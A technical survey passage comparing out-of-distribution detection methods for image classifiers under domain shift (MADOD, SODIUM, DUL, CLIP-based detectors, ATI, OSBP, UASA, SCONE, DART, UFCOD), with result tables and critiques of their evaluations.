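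Removing the invariance penalty from MADOD lowered its average AUROC over three detectors on PACS from 83.9% to 72.7%. This is better evidence for the penalty than SODIUM's ablation. But one of the three detectors is DDU, which gained most from invariance in SODIUM, and the average doesn't show how much the other two lost.

MADOD had a good AUROC on PACS, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 50.9%. On average across the possible thresholds, only about half of the images it rejected belonged to the new class.

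### What a few training domains can reveal

Training data reveal only the differences among the source domains. Suppose each domain adds a fixed vector $b_e$ to the features of all its images, and the developer looks for a weighted sum of features, $w^{\top}h(x)$, that is unaffected by which source domain an image comes from. Then $w$ must be perpendicular to every difference $b_e - b_{e'}$. With $E$ source domains, these differences span at most $E-1$ directions. A ResNet-50, the network behind MADOD, has 2,048 features, so three source domains rule out at most two directions and leave at least 2,046. If sketches shift the features in one of the remaining directions, a weighted sum that uses that direction will change, and the developer cannot detect this from the training data.

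Real domains differ by more than an added vector, and random re-rendering produces styles that no source domain has. But the translation network learned from those same source domains what can vary, so a decoder trained only on photographs, paintings and cartoons may never produce a bare pencil outline.

ColoredMNIST is an easy test because both colours occur in training, and the reversed domain changes only which digits they go with. Colouring the digits at random is enough to break the association between colour and digit.

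Sketches in PACS are a more realistic test. On these, SODIUM raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.4% to 88.0%, and accuracy from 74.3% to 76.2%. MBDG classified the sketches more accurately (81.3%), but its energy score was worse at detecting new classes, with an AUROC of 83.8%.

Detection remained difficult on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs in which each domain is a different camera location. MADOD had an AUROC of 60.7%, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. Backgrounds, lighting and camera angles differ between locations, so a detector trained on three of them may learn little that applies to a fourth.

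Invariance can also remove evidence of a new class. If cartoons differ from photographs mainly in having straight edges and flat surfaces, a network trained on both may learn to ignore these features, which also distinguish a house from an animal. The energy results on PACS and VLCS could be almost unchanged because this loss cancels out the benefit of invariance, or equally because the penalty has little effect on the energy score. To tell which, one would have to measure how far apart known and new classes are before and after adding the penalty.

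### Does better detection make classification worse?

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that popular ways of training a detector reduce accuracy on noisy images of known classes. They call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma". Long and colleagues found a different conflict, in which the images to be detected showed known objects in a new domain.

Many strong detectors use auxiliary outliers, a collection of images of other classes, during training. One common method trains the classifier to give all $K$ known classes equal probability on them. Its loss, $\ell(f,x)$, has a minimum of $\log K$. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the classification loss for csID inputs:

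$$\text{Loss}_{\text{csID}}(f) \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sqrt{\ell(f,x) - \log K}\Big] - 2d$$

The quantity $d$ measures how differently classifiers can treat csID and new-class inputs. It is the maximum, over all pairs of classifiers that the network could represent, of their average disagreement on csID inputs minus their average disagreement on new-class inputs.

The argument is that good training makes the classifier undecided about new classes, which reduces the middle term to zero. If $d$ is small, the classifier must then also be undecided about csID inputs, so it classifies them badly.

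The limit is useful only if $d$ is small. If every image has one correct label and the network can represent a classifier that always gives equal probabilities, we can calculate from the proof that $C = 1 - 2/K$. With ten classes, $C$ is 0.8, so the limit is above zero only if $d$ is below 0.4.

Suppose the network can represent a rule that separates csID from new-class inputs with an error rate $e$ in each group. Take one classifier that always outputs "dog" and another that outputs "elephant" for inputs the rule labels csID and "dog" for the rest. They disagree on a share $1-e$ of the csID inputs and a share $e$ of the new-class inputs, so $d$ is at least $1-2e$. For the limit to exceed zero, $e$ must be above 30%. The theorem therefore predicts a conflict only if the network has no good way to tell known classes in a new domain from new classes.

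Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is small because new classes are extremely diverse and some closely resemble known ones. But $d$ depends on averages, so a few close cases are not enough to make it small.

Their experiments show that the loss of accuracy can be large. They fine-tuned classifiers with auxiliary outliers, then measured accuracy on known-class test images with added Gaussian noise. The outliers were shrunken ImageNet pictures for CIFAR-10 and the other 800 classes for a 200-class version of ImageNet. DUL, listed last for each dataset, is their own method. All figures are percentages.

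| Known classes | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers, softmax score | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Equal probabilities on outliers | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margin | 96.1 | 79.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | No outliers, softmax score | 85.2 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | Equal probabilities on outliers | 84.9 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
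| ImageNet-200 | Energy margin | 84.1 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.7 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

On CIFAR-10, both common methods greatly improve detection but reduce accuracy on noisy images by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes, so a developer who tested only those would miss the loss. On ImageNet-200, the loss is at most 1.5 points, but the outliers also improve detection much less.

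How much the error on noisy images increases depends on how strongly training enforces the margin. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, a weight of 0.001 on the energy penalty lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 13.5% and raised the error on noisy images only from 9.6% to 10.3%. A weight of 0.1 lowered FPR95 further, to 6.1%, but raised the error to 24.4%.

SODIUM uses the same kind of energy margin, with artificial images as the outliers, but its accuracy rose on PACS and fell by only 2 points on VLCS. The invariance penalty may offset part of the damage to accuracy, but SODIUM's ablation includes no accuracy figures that could confirm this.

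### DUL and the two kinds of uncertainty

DUL avoids the conflict by using different quantities for classification and detection. Its network outputs a positive number for each class, interpreted as the amount of evidence for that class. Evidence of 90 for "dog" and 10 for "elephant" gives class probabilities of 90% and 10%. Evidence of 9 and 1 gives the same probabilities, but the smaller total indicates much less certainty about them.

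Fine-tuning therefore weakens the evidence on auxiliary outliers while barely changing their class probabilities. The detector rejects inputs with weak evidence, and the classifier still gives its usual answers. This is how DUL could reach an FPR95 of 5.9% on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy under noise.

However, the FPR95 in these experiments comes from comparing new classes with *clean* known-class images. A full-spectrum test would ask whether DUL accepts the noisy images too. Zhang and colleagues give a partial answer in an appendix, where they report the detector's average uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise. Higher values mean less familiar:

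| Noise variance | 0 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DUL | −21.3 | −15.6 | −12.9 |
| With DUL | −21.2 | −17.0 | −14.6 |

DUL reduces the effect of noise, but most of that effect remains. The appendix gives neither the threshold nor the spread of the values, so it's unclear how many noisy images DUL would reject. The experiments support the claim that a classifier can stay accurate under noise while its detector separates new classes from clean images, but they don't show that the detector would accept the noisy images that the classifier labels correctly.

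### Does broad pretraining supply the invariance?

CLIP was trained on such varied data that its features might already be invariant across many domains, without a penalty to enforce invariance. However, MCM, a detector built on CLIP, performs worse on corrupted images, which is evidence that the invariance is incomplete.

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, dividing closely related classes such as Dalmatians (known) and Great Pyrenees (new) between the two halves. Image style barely changes in this test, called ImageNet-X. A second version, ImageNet-FS-X, adds newly collected photographs, images in other styles and corrupted images for both known and new classes, so about half of the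 images in each group come from a different domain.

Two further tests mix images from the training conditions with wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam) or satellite images from other years (FMoW). The table gives the AUROC in percent for five of the detectors. The first three use no training images, and the last two use 16 per known class to learn better text prompts. NegLabel, CLIPN-A and NegPrompt also compare each image with texts that stand for unknown classes.

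| Detector | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN-A | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| CoOp | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| NegPrompt | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

All nine detectors lose between 3.7 and 7.3 points when ImageNet-FS-X adds the new domains. A change of domain alone would not cause this loss if the features were fully invariant. The losses aren't directly comparable with the full-spectrum results for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because those tests changed the domain of only the known classes.

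The four detectors that use training images lose 5.9 points on average, only slightly more than the 5.3 lost by the five that use none. CLIPN-A, which uses no training images, loses the most. Noda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on a few images makes detectors more dependent on the training domain. The detectors rank in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a same-style comparison would have been a reasonable way to choose among them.

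On FMoW, all nine detectors score between 51.4% and 56.4%, close to chance. The change of year is probably not the cause, because CLIP distinguishes the 31 known types of building and land use poorly in both sets of conditions. Without training images, it correctly classifies 20.1% of known-class satellite images in the training conditions and 22.6% in the new ones. Features can be invariant because they are equally uninformative in every domain, and such features don't help find new classes.

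Learning to classify the known classes better doesn't necessarily make a detector better at identifying new ones. On iWildCam photographs from new locations, training NegPrompt with 16 images per class raised accuracy from 14.7% to 37.5%, but its AUROC was only 57.6%, compared with 76.4% for MCM. Part of MCM's lead may come from an easier task, since the new classes include "empty", for pictures with no animal. A detector could score well by telling whether an animal is present, without being able to recognise an unknown species.

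## Using data from the new domain

A developer who has inputs from the new domain doesn't have to guess what it looks like. But these inputs usually have no labels, so the two-world argument still applies, and every method below needs an assumption to decide whether an unfamiliar cluster is a known class or a new one. The methods are ordered by the data they use from the new domain, starting with the entire test set and ending with about a hundred examples of known classes.

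### Assigning test images to known classes

Panareda Busto and Gall (2017), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation*, introduced a setting in which the learner receives labelled source images and the whole unlabelled test set, and only some of the test images belong to the known classes. Their method, ATI, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of each source class.
2. Assign each test image to a class or discard it as an outlier. An assignment costs the squared distance between the image and the class mean, and discarding an image costs a fixed amount $\lambda$. Choose the cheapest combination that gives every class at least one image.
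3. Find the linear transformation that brings the source class means closest to the test images assigned to them.
4. Repeat with the transformed source images until little changes, usually after three to five rounds. Then train the final classifier on the transformed source images.

The penalty $\lambda$ is halfway between the smallest and largest squared distances. If these distances range from 4 to 36 for a set of sketches, $\lambda$ is 20. ATI would normally keep a sketch at a squared distance of 10 from its closest class mean and discard one at 25. Adding a single sketch at 100 would raise $\lambda$ to 52, and ATI would then keep the sketch at 25 too.

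The premise is that an image of a known class still lies closer to its own class mean than to the others after the domain shift, and that images of new classes lie further away. Panareda Busto and Gall also had some help from the source data, which included images of ten other classes, all labelled "unknown". They used the Office dataset, which shows office objects in Amazon product pictures, SLR photographs and webcam images. Ten classes were known, and the test data also contained eleven classes that were not in the source. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six pairs of source and test domain.

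| Method | Known classes, no new classes present | Known classes, new classes present | Known and new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.0 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| Gradient reversal | 91.6 | 75.7 | 77.4 |
| ATI without discarding | 93.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| ATI | 93.7 | 82.4 | 82.9 |

Accuracy on the known classes drops for every method when new classes are present, but much less with ATI than without adaptation. Discarding outliers adds only 0.3 points, perhaps because the "unknown" class already includes many of the new-class images.

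### Why matching the whole test set can fail

Gradient reversal, the second method in the table, trains features that a separate network cannot use to tell source images from test images. Suppose the source data are half dogs and half elephants, while the test data are 35% dogs, 35% elephants and 30% houses. If the features of the two datasets have the same distribution, the houses must have features like those of source dogs and elephants, because the source contains nothing else. A detector that rejects features unlike the source's would then miss the houses. On Office, the source data included images labelled "unknown", so the features of new classes could match those of the "unknown" images instead of those of the known classes. This may be why gradient reversal still helped.

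Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, removed this help, since collecting a representative set of other classes is expensive. Their method, OSBP, gives the classifier one extra output for "unknown". Let $p$ be the probability of that output for a test image. The classifier and the network that computes the features train against each other on the loss

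$$L(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

The classifier minimises this loss, which pulls $p$ towards 0.5, while the feature network maximises it, which pushes $p$ away from 0.5 in either direction. An image with $p = 0.4$ tends to move towards the known classes, and one with $p = 0.6$ towards "unknown". If the classifier were instead trained to output $p = 1$ on test images, the feature network could increase the loss only by lowering $p$, and the new classes would again end up among the known ones.

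OSBP relies on the initial features to put most images on the correct side of 0.5. If sketches of dogs start at 0.6, training makes the mistake worse. Saito and colleagues report that OSBP beat the baselines in almost all of their Office tests. But accuracy over all classes was nearly always higher than accuracy on the known classes, which they take as a sign that OSBP rejects many known-class images from the new domain.

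### UASA

Fang and colleagues also train on the whole unlabelled test set, but do not try to match it to the source as a whole. UASA, their method in *Your Data Is Not Perfect*, has five parts:

1. Train a classifier on the source images. Its final layer has one weight vector per known class, and these vectors serve as class prototypes.
2. Compare each test image with all the other test images and with the prototypes. Turn the similarities into probabilities and train the network to lower their entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. This moves each image closer to a prototype or to similar test images, so houses can gather around other houses.
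3. Label each test image with its most probable known class, and average the entropy of the class probabilities within each label. Use these averages to compute thresholds, and reject an image if its own entropy is above the threshold.
4. Push the entropy of images that are already clearly above or below their threshold further away from it.
5. Cluster the test images and make the predictions of images with the same label more alike, giving more weight to confident pairs.

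The method relies on predictions becoming confident for known-class images during alignment while staying uncertain for new-class images. The paper describes the thresholds as specific to each image, but they depend only on the predicted class, so all images classified as "dog" share a threshold. The printed formula must also contain a mistake, because its thresholds are never above zero and entropy is never below zero, so the rule as written would reject almost every image.

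Fang and colleagues also present UASA as a method for imbalanced classes. Their formal "class-balanced" condition concerns appearance, not class sizes, but they vary class sizes in their experiments on VisDA-C, a dataset with twelve classes. With nine known classes, UASA scored almost the same when the largest class was 100 times as big as the smallest (54.1) as when it was five times as big (54.3).

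These results are HOS scores, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes (OS\*) and the share of new-class images that the method recognises as new (UNK):

$$\text{HOS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{OS}^{*} \cdot \text{UNK}}{\text{OS}^{*} + \text{UNK}}$$

A method with 80% accuracy on known classes that recognises only 10% of new-class images has an HOS of 17.8, so a badly placed threshold alone can greatly lower the score. The table shows the average HOS on three datasets.

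| Method | Trains on the test images | DomainNet | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 19.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 |
| Energy | No | 36.2 | 44.1 | 25.5 |
| OSBP | Yes | 62.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| DANCE | Yes | 63.3 | 58.1 | 44.1 |
| OVANet | Yes | 66.4 | 57.6 | 48.7 |
| UASA | Yes | 70.0 | 61.1 | 52.4 |

UASA leads the next-best method by 3 to 4 points on each dataset. Within DomainNet, its lead ranges from 0.1 points (clip art to paintings) to 9.7 points (sketches to photographs). Its much larger lead over the softmax and energy scores is not a fair comparison, because those scores use no data from the test domain.

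On VisDA-C, removing the alignment step lowered the average from 52.4 to 46.5. Removing the thresholds instead lowered it to 47.7, and removing the clustering lowered it to 47.5, so no single part accounts for most of the improvement.

Unusually, 300 of the 345 classes in the DomainNet test are new. UASA also trains on the same images it later classifies, although without their labels. This suits sorting a fixed archive once, but the results don't show how well UASA would handle images that arrive after training.

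### A mixture collected during use

A deployed classifier constantly receives unlabelled inputs, and developers can collect these for further training. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) models such data as a mixture of ordinary known-class inputs, shifted known-class inputs and new classes:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_s-\pi_c)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{csID}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{new}}$$

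In one experiment with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, $\pi_c$ is 0.5 and $\pi_s$ is 0.1. A thousand collected images would then consist of 400 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 500 corrupted ones and 100 house numbers from SVHN. A detector that rejected everything unlike the clean training images would reject 600 images, 500 of them wrongly.

The proposed method, SCONE, uses the mixture together with the labelled training data. Its central constraint is that known-class training images should have an energy below a margin $\eta$, which means an energy score above $-\eta$. A more negative $\eta$ makes the constraint stricter. The constraint can separate corrupted CIFAR-10 images from house numbers only if lowering the energy of clean images also lowers the energy of corrupted ones. That is plausible for mild noise or blur, which leaves most of the object visible, but less plausible for a change from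 photographs to sketches.

According to the paper, SCONE is better than methods designed for accuracy under covariate shift, both at classifying shifted images and at detecting new classes. It also outperforms competing detectors, although choosing the margin $\eta$ involves a trade-off. The margin has little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. However, the new classes in each test come from the same dataset as those in the training mixture, so the results apply to new classes already present in the collected inputs. A class that first appears later could be harder to detect.

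### DART and a stream of batches

DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, adapts while the system is running and needs neither retraining nor stored training data. It receives unlabelled images in batches and keeps two prototypes, one for known classes and one for new classes:

1. In the first batch, compute the maximum softmax probability of every image. Split the batch in two with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
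2. Average the features of the confident group to get the known-class prototype, and those of the other group to get the new-class prototype.
3. Score each image in the next batch by its distances $d_K$ and $d_N$ from the known-class and new-class prototypes:

$$S_{\text{DART}}(x) = 1 - \frac{d_K}{d_K + d_N} = \frac{d_N}{d_K+d_N}$$

4. Split the batch by these scores, again with Otsu's method. Leave out images that are unusually far from their group's prototype, and average the features of the rest.
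5. Move each prototype one fifth of the way towards its group's new average, so that errors in a single batch have limited influence.

The earlier one-feature example shows how this can prevent a reversed ranking. Known classes were at 0 and new classes at 4 until corruption moved them to −3 and 1. Once the prototypes reach these positions, a known-class image at −2.5 is 0.5 from the known-class prototype and 3.5 from the new-class prototype, so its score is 3.5/4 = 0.875. A new-class image at 0.5 scores 0.125.

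A sudden change can still cause temporary errors. If the prototypes are at 0 and 4 when the corruption begins, known-class images at −3 score 0.70 and new-class images at 1 score 0.75. DART therefore mislabels the two groups and moves the prototypes to 0.2 and 2.6. It also mislabels the next batch, but by the third batch the prototypes are at 0.36 and 1.48, and the scores are 0.57 for known classes and 0.43 for new ones.

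DART computes a score at each of several layers and averages the scores, because different corruptions affect different layers. In one comparison, noise did more damage in the later layers and motion blur in the earlier ones. Averaging made the results more consistent across corruptions. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and textures as the new ones, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 26 for the best single layer.

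### How DART decides which group is known

A method that splits a batch into two groups must also identify which group is known. DART uses softmax confidence for this, both at the start and in a later check called flip correction. In every tenth batch, it averages the features of the images classified as known by softmax confidence. It swaps the two prototypes if the known-class prototype is both more than twice as far from this average as the new-class prototype and less similar to it in direction. On corrupted CIFAR-100, flip correction raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

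DART therefore relies on known classes generally still receiving higher softmax probabilities than new classes under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues tested a case where this probably fails, by corrupting the known-class ImageNet photographs at the highest severity and the new-class images less strongly. The AUROC fell to 0.29% with mild corruption of the new classes and 0.36% with moderate corruption, because DART separated the two groups almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round. Lee and colleagues suspect that the badly corrupted known classes had lower softmax probabilities, so the correction never took effect. They consider such unequal corruption unlikely when all inputs come from the same environment.

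The main tests apply the same corruption to both groups. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over five sets of new classes, with the best competing method in brackets.

| Known classes and network | DART, corrupted | Best other, corrupted | DART, clean | Best other, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RegNetY-16GF | 89.05 | 80.01 (ODIN) | 96.13 | 91.03 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 96.30 | 84.18 (LoCoOp) | 99.65 | 97.14 (LoCoOp) |
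| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.69 | 83.56 (OODD) | 89.78 | 91.93 (OODD) |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 68.60 | 72.43 (OODD) | 94.31 | 91.09 (OODD) |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 81.28 | 73.38 (NNGuide) | 88.03 | 91.54 (Mahalanobis, scaled) |

DART does best on ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 89.05%, but its results vary widely. The AUROC is at least 93.0% for four of the five sets of new classes and only 66.6% for ImageNet-O, a set of objects from outside ImageNet's classes. DART's lead also depends on the network. On a ResNet-50, it reached 88.0% on corrupted images, compared with 86.5% for ODIN. The result depends heavily on how the first batch is split, and using ODIN instead of softmax for that split raised it to 93.8%.

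On CIFAR-100, OODD has a higher AUROC than DART with two of the three networks when images are corrupted. OODD also adapts during use by collecting features of unusual test inputs, but it compares them with stored training features. On ImageNet, this requires about 5.3 gigabytes of memory, while DART requires 0.04 megabytes.

DART nevertheless has a slightly lower FPR95 than OODD on corrupted CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet (52.7% compared with 54.4%), and a much lower one with ViT-Tiny (44.3% compared with 65.6%). This pattern could arise if DART separates the groups well under most corruptions but swaps them under a few. For example, an AUROC of 95% in three quarters of cases and 5% in the rest would average 72.5%.

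### When new classes are rare or varied

Each batch in DART's main tests contains 100 known-class and 100 new-class images. Few real systems would receive such a high share of new-class images, so Lee and colleagues also tested other proportions, using a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the source of new classes. In the last three rows, they first gave DART five balanced batches and then updated the prototypes more slowly.

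| Share of new-class inputs | Start | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ordinary | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| 20% | Ordinary | 93.9% | 23.0% |
| 10% | Ordinary | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| 10% | Five balanced batches | 96.2% | 14.0% |
| 5% | Five balanced batches | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| 1% | Five balanced batches | 89.2% | 30.2% |

Starting with balanced batches makes a large difference, but they are hard for a user to provide. If those batches also had 200 images each, DART received 500 new-class images before the test began. A stream with 1% new-class inputs would take 250 batches to supply as many, and someone would have to pick them out to balance the batches.

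Even an AUROC of 89.2% leaves many false alarms when new classes are this rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class inputs would wrongly reject 495 of them. It would also reject about 70 of the new-class inputs, so only one rejection in eight would be correct. Otsu's method splits a batch into two groups even if the batch contains no new classes.

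Processing images one at a time causes a similar difficulty at the start, because a single image cannot be split into two groups. Lee and colleagues therefore collected a small balanced set first. With 20 images, DART reached 93.7% on iNaturalist but only 68.7% on Places. With 200 images, it reached 76.1% on Places, compared with 96.3% when it processed images in batches of 200.

DART also has trouble with varied new classes because it represents them all by a single prototype, their average, at each layer. Suppose known classes lie at 0 and two new classes at −4 and 4. The average of the new classes is also 0, so the known and new prototypes coincide even though all the groups are well separated. Mixtures of two new-class datasets still gave an AUROC between 91% and 94.8% on a ResNet-50. With all five datasets mixed, it fell to 68.08%, compared with 95.4% when DART was tested on them one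 at a time on clean images. Lee and colleagues argue that such extreme mixtures are rare in practice, since a car's camera might encounter an unfamiliar vehicle but not a satellite image.

### One hundred examples of known classes

A developer may be able to confirm that a few inputs from the new domain all belong to known classes, without recording which class each belongs to. Unlabelled mixtures lack this information. If 100 sketches are known to show dogs or elephants, an unfamiliar cluster that contains them can't consist only of new classes.

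Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use 80 to 150 such examples as a reference set. Their method, UFCOD, starts with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and records the model's estimate $\epsilon_t$ of the noise at each level $t$. Two sums then summarise the image:

$$f_1 = \sum_t \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert^2, \qquad f_2 = \sum_t \lVert \epsilon_{t+1} - \epsilon_t \rVert^2$$

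UFCOD computes two values for each image. One measures the size of the estimates, and the other measures how abruptly they change from one noise level to the next. UFCOD scores a new image by how close its two values are to those of the reference images, giving the most weight to the closest references. This relies on new-class images differing from the references in these values.

Li and colleagues use "cross-domain" differently from the rest of the literature on shifted classes. They train one diffusion model on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and reuse it when the known images come from CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The reference images and the known-class test images still come from the same dataset, so the same-domain assumption holds for the known classes.

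UFCOD averaged an AUROC of 93.7% over 12 pairs of known and new datasets. DiffPath, an earlier diffusion-based detector, averaged 93.1% using a full training set, so the main advance is that UFCOD needs far fewer images. The choice of reference images makes little difference. In one comparison, selecting them to represent the known data well improved the AUROC by one point over choosing them at random.

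UFCOD was much weaker than its average suggests when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes and CIFAR-100 the new ones, with an AUROC of only 54.7%. Since the two datasets look alike, this result suggests that the two sums mainly capture appearance. A hospital that used 100 normal scans from a new scanner as its reference set would face much the same problem. Those scans would help UFCOD accept the new scanner's images, but it might then also accept scans of an unfamiliar disease, because they would come from the same scanner.

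A small reference set can also miss known classes. If a class makes up 1% of the known-class inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A detector might then reject that class in the new domain as if it were a new class, because the reference set has no examples of it.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

The reported scores come from tests that differ in more than the method.

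| Method | Data from the test domain | Known classes in the test | New classes available beforehand | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASA | Whole unlabelled test set | Shifted | The test images themselves | HOS |
| SCONE | Unlabelled mixture | Ordinary and shifted | Images from the same dataset | Accuracy and detection, reported separately |
| DART | Unlabelled batches | Shifted or clean | Images in earlier batches | AUROC, averaged over batches |
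| UFCOD | 80 to 150 known-class images | Same dataset as the references | None | AUROC |

UFCOD's 93.7% is higher than DART's 89.05%, but UFCOD's known classes stay in the reference domain, while DART's figure is for severely corrupted images. However, DART receives new-class images in every batch, whereas UFCOD receives none before the test.

HOS and AUROC aren't comparable either. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the detector had an AUROC of 92% and a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class inputs and 36% of new-class inputs. If the classifier labels 80% of the accepted known-class inputs correctly, its accuracy on known classes is 76%. The detector rejects the other 64% of new-class inputs, so the system's HOS is 69.5. The same system can therefore have an HOS close to UASA's 70.0 on DomainNet and an AUROC above DART's 89.05%.

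DART's evaluation also calculates the AUROC within each batch and averages the results, so it never compares images from different batches. If the scores drift over time, each batch can have a good AUROC even though no single threshold works for all of them.

Comparisons within one paper are more informative, provided the methods receive the same data. ODIN uses no information from earlier batches, so DART's nine-point lead on corrupted ImageNet partly reflects the benefit of that information. OODD is a better comparison because it receives the same stream as DART, although it also has the training features. It trails DART by 15 points on corrupted ImageNet and leads by 6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet.
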